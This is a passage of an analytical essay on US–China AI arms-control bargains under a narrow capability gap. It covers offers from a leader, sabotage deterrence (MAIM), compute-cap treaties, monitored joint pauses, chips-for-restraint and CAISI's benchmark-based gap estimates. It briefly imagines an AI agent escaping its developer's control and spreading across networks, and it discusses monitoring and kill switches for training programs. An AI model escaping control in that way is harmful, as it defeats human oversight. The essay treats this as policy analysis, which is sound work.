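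A simple calculation shows how the value of an offer depends on the length of the lead. Suppose the leader promises not to exploit its advantage while it lasts, each month of that promise is worth one unit to the follower, and the limits the follower must accept in return take away five units. With a lead of 48 months, roughly the length of the American atomic monopoly, the follower gains 43 units on balance. With a lead of eight months, it gains three. Eight months is Chris McGuire's estimate of the AI gap in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written just before the Beijing summit. McGuire, who worked on AI policy toward China in the Biden White House, thinks tighter controls could stretch the gap to 18 or 24 months.

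| Lead today | Value of the offer to the follower | Share of that value lost by waiting a month | Time until the offer is worth less than it costs the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 48 | 2 percent | 43 months |
| 24 months | 24 | 4 percent | 19 months |
| 18 months | 18 | 6 percent | 13 months |
| 8 months | 8 | 13 percent | 3 months |

An offer made from an eight-month lead is worth a sixth as much as one made from a 48-month lead. Each month of waiting lowers the offer's value by one unit in every row, so a short lead does not lose value any faster in absolute terms. The offer is more urgent with a short lead because there is less time to make it, as the last column shows. A leader with a four-year lead can deliberate for more than three years, while a leader with an eight-month lead has three months before the follower would no longer give anything in return.

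The same figures can support the opposite view. If the follower would lose nine units under the limits instead of five, an offer from an eight-month lead is already worthless and hurrying is pointless. A short lead is therefore a reason to ask quickly for something small, as Beall does, but a poor basis for requesting anything like Stimson's freeze.

The calculation assumes that the lead shrinks by one month every month. If the gap holds steady, the offer keeps its value. It also treats every month of lead as equally valuable. If AI advances so fast that a month's lead is worth six months of atomic monopoly, an eight-month lead is worth as much as 48 months of atomic monopoly. The calculation further assumes that both governments know how long the lead is and that the follower believes the promise. It leaves out anything else the leader might add to the offer, such as chips.

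### Not knowing who will win

The second argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly outperform humans in almost every field. Rivals who cannot tell which of them will build such a machine first have a reason to agree in advance to share the benefits, since each might otherwise get nothing. Even the leader would give up nothing it is sure of having. Bostrom thought this favored early collaboration. As the rivals get closer to building the machine, it becomes clearer who is ahead, and the front-runner then has less reason to share.

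Stimson could not have used this argument, because by September 1945 the United States had already won the race for the bomb. In that respect, near-parity makes the case for an AI agreement stronger than the case for an atomic one.

A narrower lead can greatly increase what the two sides gain from an agreement. Suppose the winner of the race gets a prize of 100, the loser gets nothing, and each side values a share four times as large only twice as much. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would accept a guaranteed share as small as 81 instead of racing, and the follower would accept as little as 1. That leaves a gain of 18 for them to divide. If the leader's chance is only 60 percent, it would accept 36 and the follower 16, which leaves 48. The leader would prefer even an equal split to the race as long as its chance of winning was below about 71 percent.

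These gains depend on each side valuing the second half of the prize less than the first. That is plausible for medicine or economic growth, but less so for military power, where a state with half may feel threatened by whoever has the other half. If the value of a share rises in proportion to its size, the gains from sharing disappear, and the two sides benefit only from avoiding the race.

The argument also needs both sides to judge their chances realistically. If each thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each will demand more than 56 of the 100 and they cannot agree. A close race makes such mutual optimism possible, whereas nobody in 1945 could have believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. There are signs of this optimism in 2026. In May, Anthropic wrote that people would very likely look back on the year as the "breakaway opportunity for American AI". In September, Global Times'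 *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) approvingly quoted the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, as saying that China could catch up with American developers that year.

Even rivals who agreed on the odds would face the commitment problem once one of them had won. An agreement to divide the benefits would be easier to enforce if the two sides shared them as they went along.

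### Contact before a crisis

Kissinger and Allison proposed starting with a conversation between the American and Chinese leaders. Supporters of regular contact think such conversations are worth having even if they produce no agreement. Officials who have never met would find it hard to judge, in an emergency, whether an attack by an AI system was deliberate or accidental. Near-parity makes this more pressing because two countries eight months apart would be handling similarly dangerous systems at nearly the same time, whereas a country four years ahead would meet most dangers alone and could warn the other.

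Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University makes the least demanding proposal, which is to begin by exchanging information about AI risks and ways of assessing them, without expecting an agreement at that stage. The leader gives up little in such an exchange. China Focus' prize essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) starts from the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 that a human, not an AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

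The Cold War is ambiguous evidence for this argument. Kissinger and Allison point out that Washington and Moscow found shared interests while each was still doing all it could to achieve superiority. But McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, writes that nuclear negotiations between the two governments produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of the crisis, they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. On this reading, they made progress only after they had been frightened. Supporters of early talks can answer that the crisis might have ended in war, and that nobody would choose to rely on another crisis.

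The first official talks on AI between the two countries, in Geneva in May 2024, are not encouraging either. According to McGuire, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Beall agrees that the meeting achieved nothing and blames a lack of American leverage, which he thought the United States had gained by 2026. McGuire still concedes that a dialogue could build relationships and prepare for later negotiations. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also thought that the channel the two governments opened that September was unlikely to bring substantial cooperation soon, but that modest steps might lead to closer ties.

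The case for contact is the easiest of the three to accept because it hardly depends on who is ahead. For the same reason, it is little help in deciding whether the leader should offer to give anything up.

### Widening the lead first

A rival school also wants the United States to make an offer, but later. Its members think that American policy can lengthen the lead, and that the United States will get better terms with a longer one.

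Some American officials already held a version of this view in October 2022, when Biden restricted chip sales to China. He presented the policy partly as a way to restore American competitiveness. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council also saw it as arms control, because denying the Chinese military the chips might slow its work on AI weapons and give governments time to write rules.

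In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a treaty between close rivals would be unstable, because if a few months' lead could be decisive, either side could abandon the treaty and race to win. He wrote that a two-year lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, for instance by pausing for six months at a dangerous point, while a two-month lead would leave no room to slow down for safety. He proposed offering China a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety norms and a ban on the technology's spread.

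Aschenbrenner modeled his proposed deal with China on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which states gave up the bomb in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. The precedent does not fit well, because the main rival of the United States helped create that regime and kept its own arsenal, whereas Aschenbrenner would have China accept the position of the states without weapons. By Kissinger and Allison's account, Washington and Moscow worked together because both feared the spread of nuclear weapons to other states. Aschenbrenner's timing also makes the commitment problem as severe as it can be, since the country promising noninterference would be about to become unbeatable. He expected a tremendous temptation to strike first, and offered the deal partly to avert last-ditch attacks.

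Dario Amodei proposed something similar the same year in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage quoted in *The Hopium Wars*, a critique by the physicist Max Tegmark, a coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by securing its chip supply and denying chips to adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with more and more countries that supported its strategy, much as the Atoms for Peace program of the 1950s shared civilian nuclear technology. The worst adversaries would be isolated. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes the bargain for these adversaries as a sweetener to stop competing with the democracies, which would then use the same technology to defeat censorship in those countries.

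This last aim would make the offer very hard for Beijing to accept. Aschenbrenner would promise to leave China's political system alone, while Amodei hoped to open it up. Stimson had dropped a similar idea about Russia because he expected it to cause too much resentment.

Amodei has since changed his position on timing more than on chips. In June 2026 he was still calling for a coalition that shared chips among its members and denied them to adversaries, though he hoped the whole world would eventually join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, he added coordination with authoritarian governments on slowing AI as the third step of a plan, and said the steps need not come strictly in order. Any American slowdown would be "limited by the lead" over China, a phrase that Shultz quotes with disapproval in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador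 to China* (2026). On the eight-month estimate of that lead, a slowdown could delay American AI by at most eight months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei argued that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. In December he said a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

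In 2024, Amodei proposed making the bargain after the democracies had gained their advantage, but by late 2026 he wanted to negotiate while they were still building it. Aschenbrenner's current position is less clear. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 he was running an AI-focused hedge fund of about $1.5 billion.

McGuire's version of the strategy is the most specific. He sees three options for Washington: let China catch up and hope it behaves well, wait for a disaster that frightens both countries, or apply "maximum pressure" through export controls and negotiate afterward. He prefers the third, arguing that a Chinese government that saw a wide and growing gap would want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits of its own, and would keep to them for fear that superior American models would detect cheating. For the May summit he recommended a dialogue confined to safety,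 with no negotiation over export controls. Anthropic also argued in May that engagement with China works best from a large advantage, and thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was achievable if Washington acted at once.

### Weakness and resentment

An offer made because a lead is ending may look like an admission of decline. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists believe arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its fall. Beall heard a similar view in Beijing when he mentioned how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. His counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." People who hold this view may assume that a side making concessions is in trouble.

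*Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025), in the American magazine *The National Interest*, complained that the United States had offered China chips, received little in return, and was selling something the Chinese did not want. But that was a commercial concession with no request for limits on AI, so it is weak evidence about how Beijing would respond to a proposal for mutual restraint.

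Widening the lead first avoids looking weak but risks hardening China's position. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Chinese commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Amodei had written that his measures could widen that lead significantly over three to five years. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* had raised the same difficulty with Kissinger and Allison's plan, since Washington would be asking Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while enforcing export controls aimed at China. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control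 Dilemma* recounts an old argument that strict controls may also encourage rivals to develop technology better than America's.

Resentment has not stopped the two governments from talking. Beall's hosts in Beijing complained about export controls and restrictions on remote access to American computing, then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. He takes this as proof that pressure works. It shows at least that talks can continue under pressure, though agreeing to meet is much easier than accepting a limit.

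The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how much hardening would matter. An offer made today from an eight-month lead is worth eight units, and the follower loses five by accepting its limits, which leaves three to bargain over. If tighter controls stretched the lead to 18 months, that would rise to 13. Suppose the controls take a year to work and the lead is gone by then if they fail. Waiting is still better if the controls have more than about a 23 percent chance of working, which is a low threshold. But if years of denial made Beijing so suspicious that it would lose 15 units by accepting the same limits, even complete success would leave only three, the same as today.

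## The view that near-equals need a different bargain

Washington would be trading something China lacks for China's agreement to limits, whether it makes its offer now or waits until tighter export controls have widened its lead. Another group of writers thinks this kind of deal is wrong for two countries whose models are months apart. In their view, each government already has most of what the other could share, and worries about what the other will build next. The two can usefully trade restraint instead, with each stopping or slowing the same dangerous activity on condition that the other does too.

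Stimson's terms were formally mutual, but only the United States had any bombs to stop making. The Soviet Union would have promised not to finish developing a weapon that American engineers had already built and would still know how to build. The United States and China both have large AI programs under way, so both have something to stop.

This bargain also addresses a common American objection to restraint. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress. An American promise that lapsed as soon as China broke its own would answer his objection, provided Washington learned of the breach in time.

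Equal terms have another advantage when the gap is narrow. Neither government can make a leader's offer until both agree on which is ahead, and they may not agree when they are nearly equal.

| | Leader's offer, on the 1945 pattern | Restraint for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives what | The leader gives up part of an advantage it has; the follower accepts limits on a program that has yet to succeed | Both stop or slow the same activity |
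| Who must submit to inspection | Mainly the follower at first, then the leader as it disarms | Both, from the first day |
| If one side cheats | The follower keeps what it has learned; the leader can resume from in front | The other side resumes; the cheat keeps any head start it gained before discovery |
| If the lead changes hands | The terms no longer fit, because the new leader has promised to give up nothing | The terms still apply, though the new leader may be tempted to leave |

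The main drawback of equal terms, shown in the second row, is that Chinese inspectors would need access to American data centers at the start, which would create the risk of leaks that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Near-equals might restrain each other without a signed agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that fear would be enough. They called their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

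Suppose one country is about to hand all its AI research over to AI systems, which will then design their own successors. Its rival is alarmed because the first country may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the result, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. The rival would therefore interfere with the project, covertly at first, then with open cyberattacks, and finally by attacking the data centers themselves. The first country foresees this, so it does not begin. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) classes this outcome as a reciprocal slowdown. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the threat would give both governments a reason to accept inspections, which could lead to a formal agreement.

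Critics have attacked nearly every step. A saboteur has to know when to act, and Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI advances gradually and developers might hide or scatter their data centers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects mainly that a rival's progress is hard to observe. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting the development of superintelligence, points out that the reasoning is circular. A government must be able to see into its rival's projects before it can threaten them effectively, but it is supposed to get that view by making threats.

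Sabotage might also achieve too little. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games behind MIRI's analysis, the two countries often sabotaged each other's projects, but both carried on more slowly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He expects a "hair-trigger" standoff in which each side studies the other's research for signs of danger and sometimes misreads them. If developers made their projects hard to hack or infiltrate, missiles would be the only threat left, which *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable.

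Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their scheme. They write that, on most projections, fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines, pointing out that nobody has taken down the American power grid even though Washington has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. Their reply is reasonable on red lines but weaker on delay, because a government that believes it is racing for survival may accept a slower program and keep going.

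The argument also depends heavily on what happens to the gap. Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that China was only about six months behind and that progress was steady. If that continued, neither country could dominate the other, and neither would have much reason to risk a war over data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. If it ran ten times as fast as human research, a country that started six months early would make five years of ordinary progress before its rival began.

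A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts part of their argument, that both governments would have less incentive to sabotage if they were confident the gap would stay small throughout. MAIM therefore does not need parity, and it would be of little use if parity were stable. It matters when one side threatens to pull away, and it fails if that side moves fast enough to protect itself before anyone strikes. It works better than a leader's offer if the lead changes hands. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents asked how the United States might respond if Beijing got ahead.

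Mazarr proposes almost the reverse, with Washington and Beijing formally promising not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also watch the other closely, disperse and harden its own facilities, and make sure it did not fall far behind. He thinks superintelligence will arrive unevenly through many small steps, so there will be no single moment when one country wins. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. His plan needs something close to parity, because a country falling far behind would find it hard to keep its promise not to attack.

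### Caps on training

A treaty capping training would set the same limit for both sides. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much fuller draft for MIRI's technical governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. Other states could join the agreement but would not necessarily sit on the council. Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The cap is lower than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's R1, but people could keep using existing models.

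To enforce the cap, governments would find the AI chips that already exist and track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what a chip was doing.

Counting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would yield a model as good as a run of 10²⁴ yields today. The agreement would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers,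 which the drafters think is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If a state broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could sabotage its project as a last resort.

Proposals of this kind differ widely on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that only four specify a limit, with outright bans starting at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. That thousandfold difference amounts to more than six years of efficiency gains at the rate Scher and colleagues use, so two governments could agree to a cap in principle and still be far from agreeing on where to set it.

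Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that somebody in a third country might catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused. They therefore want every country bound by the agreement. A single limit would also be a bigger loss for whichever country had more chips, since it would leave more of them unusable for large training runs.

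The follower also has a reason to hesitate, because a cap on new training would leave each country with the models it already has, and the follower's would be worse. China might accept being a few months behind on those terms, but probably not several years, so a cap becomes harder to agree on as the gap grows.

### How long a pause could hold

The most detailed plan for a joint pause comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends what the group calls Plan A. The American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. This delays superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise arrive. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan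 as essentially an arms control deal in which neither country has to worry about the other cutting corners.

Plan A would also deliberately keep the two countries close together. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it, developers would publish what happens in their training data centers, including their methods, and several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had added under it. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers, or the data centers could be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

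This is the opposite of widening the lead first. Governments that now guard their chips and models would have to change a great deal to accept it. Some people in the industry want to start preparing for a pause. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Semafor reported that supporters of faster AI development dismissed Plan A's premise that superintelligence would destroy humanity.

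Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examined how long such a pause could last, using an economic model with a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, the follower initially makes 81 percent of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. It has fewer ideas left to absorb as it catches up, so it would need 12 months to reach a leader that had stopped. The 12-month figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, not a measurement, and Gan fitted the model to it.

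In a joint pause, those 12 months are the warning time, the period the leader has to notice and respond if the follower secretly starts again. It shrinks as both countries accumulate chips, because a secret program with more chips runs faster. If computing capacity doubles every six months, the warning time falls to 5.74 months after two years. A shorter warning time requires closer monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries once the warning time drops below 6.89 months, in the nineteenth month.

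| Terms of the pause | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |
| Plan A's intended pause | 60 months |

These results depend on chips continuing to accumulate. An agreement that also limited new chips would let the pause hold longer, and MIRI's draft, which keeps large groups of chips under monitoring, might make secret programs easier to find. But another of Gan's results weighs against the idea that near-equality makes a bargain easier. If the follower is still six months behind but has as many chips as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and with the example's other numbers unchanged, the pause would not hold even at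 the start.

An agreement between two exactly level countries holds only if a cheat would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to win. If a three-month lead would be enough to win, no monitoring they would be willing to pay for is sufficient. Near-parity makes equal terms fairer and easier to propose but harder to police. The figures are illustrative, but the direction of the effect is plausible, since a rival close behind needs to cheat for less time.

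Vaynman, now writing with Tristan Volpe, wants to make policing easier by changing what inspectors examine. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems are so similar that checking one exposes the other. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable, for example by using separate hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. A cartel could work despite a gap as long as the leading firms of both countries belonged to it. A state could still cheat in an obvious way, by running a military system on civilian hardware.

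### Dangers from other groups and from accidents

Governments may be able to agree on limiting third parties even when they cannot agree to limit each other. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another. He worries more that it could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or turn societies against themselves. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) makes a similar case about existing models. It reports that American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and argues that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same and that criminals anywhere could misuse either country's models.

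A joint program could begin with a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Each government would make its own companies test new models for those abilities before release. Models without them would face no further rules, but companies would have to protect models that have them from theft and control who used them. The two governments could also warn each other about groups trying to obtain such models. Mazarr suggests similar coordination on terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

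This bargain can work despite a gap because the danger depends on what a model can do. A Chinese model that can help a terrorist remains dangerous even if American models are two years ahead. Near-parity makes Chinese cooperation necessary, because if only American models were dangerous, Washington could regulate them by itself. The burden would probably be unequal, though. A company cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it, so rules against misuse would restrict developers that publish their best models the most. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see such models as a long-term advantage in winning users around the world.

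Notifying each other of incidents would require even less. The two governments would agree on which incidents to report, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control and spreading through foreign computer networks. The government of the country where the agent originated would alert the other at once and explain what the agent could do and how to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an AI system could imitate another country's coding style, and that an attack by AI agents might have no clear author. A government that had been alerted would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

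Notification works whatever the size of the gap, because neither side would have to slow down or admit inspectors. But it is the easiest promise to break, because a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing failure or could use a false notice to cover a real attack. Kreps, in her own chapter of the same volume, thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and even imperfect notices might reduce that uncertainty.

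These smaller agreements could prepare for larger ones. MIRI's team would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, because it sees no political will for its full agreement. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to get verification methods ready before anyone needs them.

### Chip access for restraint

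Chips are the exception to near-equality, so Washington could still offer them in return for restraint.

O'Keefe (2024) proposes one version of this exchange in *Chips for Peace*. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe ones, and jointly deny chips and cloud computing to states that stayed outside. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its own access to both. The United States and its democratic allies could enforce this because, by O'Keefe's 2024 estimate, they contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state could not import advanced chips until an international agency had certified its AI rules.

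Both schemes resemble the 1945 offer more closely than the others in this group, because the leader would give the follower something it lacks. They also have the same weakness. As O'Keefe warns, the follower may keep what it has received and then break its promise. Selling the chips gradually would help at first. If Washington agreed to supply 1.2 million chips in twelve equal deliveries, China would forfeit 1.1 million by breaking the agreement after the first delivery, but only 100,000 by breaking it after the eleventh. Access to chips in foreign data centers would be easier to withdraw, so Beijing might not want to depend on it.

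Trading chips for restraint requires a US lead in chips, not in models, and it fails as China learns to make its own. O'Keefe left open whether China should be a member, but thought that leaving it out would seriously weaken the scheme if China built an independent chip industry. Chip sales could also undermine a later pause, because in Gan's model a follower with more chips leaves the leader less warning. The chips Washington sold in return for restraint would also let China abandon that restraint quickly, so the sales make sense only if monitoring improves along with them.

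### What Chinese officials and scholars propose

Chinese officials tend to frame the problem as one of equal rights. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, China's government said that every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back, a description that would cover both American export controls and a chip alliance of democracies. It also wanted AI to stay under human control and supported discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI.

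An agreement on equal terms fits this language much better than an offer from the leader, because Beijing would not have to accept the role of follower. However, MIRI's agreement would put two governments in charge of what everyone else may train, which is hard to reconcile with equal rights for all countries. A United Nations body would also be the kind of large forum that Stimson thought was the wrong place to begin.

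At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that "we have both the capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good, The Business Times reported. He did not say which systems a limit should cover or who would verify compliance. The Fudan University analysis of a joint pause is closer to what MIRI and the AI Futures Project have in mind, but it was written by scholars and does not commit the Chinese government.

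Chinese experts may also disagree with the Americans about what they are trying to prevent. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that they expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use across the economy matters as much as having the best model, rather than an approaching moment of decisive disadvantage. People who think this way have little reason to make the threats against American data centers that MAIM depends on. They might find a cap on the largest training runs fairly easy to accept if it left them free to spread the models they already had.

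Researchers from the two countries have begun to compare views. In early 2025 Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a joint network for research on AI development and safety, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. In March 2026 members of the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan to compare how each country regulates its most advanced models. The following month, according to *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), Kelly, Beall and Elmgren traveled to China to argue that loss of control over AI is a danger the two countries share. They went as private researchers and could not offer restraint on Washington's behalf.

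## How far Chinese models trail American ones

People who argue about an American offer tend to cite a single figure for the gap, usually six or eight months, but many others circulated in 2026. The US government put the best Chinese model about eight months behind, Stanford University put it 2.7 percent behind, and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing said two to three months. Developers in both countries release new models every few weeks, so the estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. Most of the disagreement comes from which tests people choose and how they convert scores into months.

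### From scores to months

The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. People who call China "six months behind" nearly always mean the backward-looking gap, which they can work out from past scores. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, talent and the pace of research.

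If both countries improved at the same steady rate, the two gaps would be equal. Suppose each gains two points a month on some scale and the follower is ten points behind. The follower is then where the leader was five months ago, and it will reach the leader's current level in five months. If the leader suddenly releases a model ten points better, the follower is still where the leader was five months ago, but it now needs ten months to gain the 20 points that separate them.

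Even the backward-looking gap depends on which American model analysts use for comparison, because two models rarely get exactly the same score. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months before Kimi K2.6, scored 150, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before it, scored 153.5. American developers passed Kimi K2.6's level between those two releases, so the gap was five to eight months. Analysts can avoid choosing a single model by drawing a trend line through each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines, but a smooth line hides any sudden change of pace.

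The backward-looking gap also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest when a new Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. If a Chinese model matches a four-month-old American model at launch and its successor takes six months to arrive, the gap rises from four months to ten and averages seven. A company's launch-day comparison can therefore show a much smaller gap than a long-run average, even when both are accurate.

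The best-known long-run average, from Epoch AI, is of this kind. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and measured the time since the leading American model was last at or below its level, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged seven months, with a low of four months and a high of 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data end around December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

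### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The official American estimate comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had seen, and concluded that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months (CAISI 2026).

CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from school testing. Examiners who give many students many questions can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. In its one-parameter version, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's capability, θ, minus the task's difficulty, δ:

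chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a one-half chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted the values of capability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best matched the scores of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI then expressed capability in points, on a scale where 200 points roughly triple the odds of success and 400 multiply them by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro makes its odds of success about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to one, so it succeeds about 93 percent of the time.

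| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5 percent | 43 percent |
| Middling | 50 percent | 93 percent |
| Easy | 95 percent | 99.6 percent |

The same lead makes a large difference on hard and medium tasks and almost none on easy ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro would average 50 percent and GPT-5.5 about 79 percent. Their actual scores were close to that on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, at 44 and 78 percent.

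The next table gives CAISI's scores in percent for these models and two others. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (CTF-Archive) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 | 66 |
| Software, private test (PortBench) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 | 80 |
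| Software, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | No score | 63 | 79 | No score |
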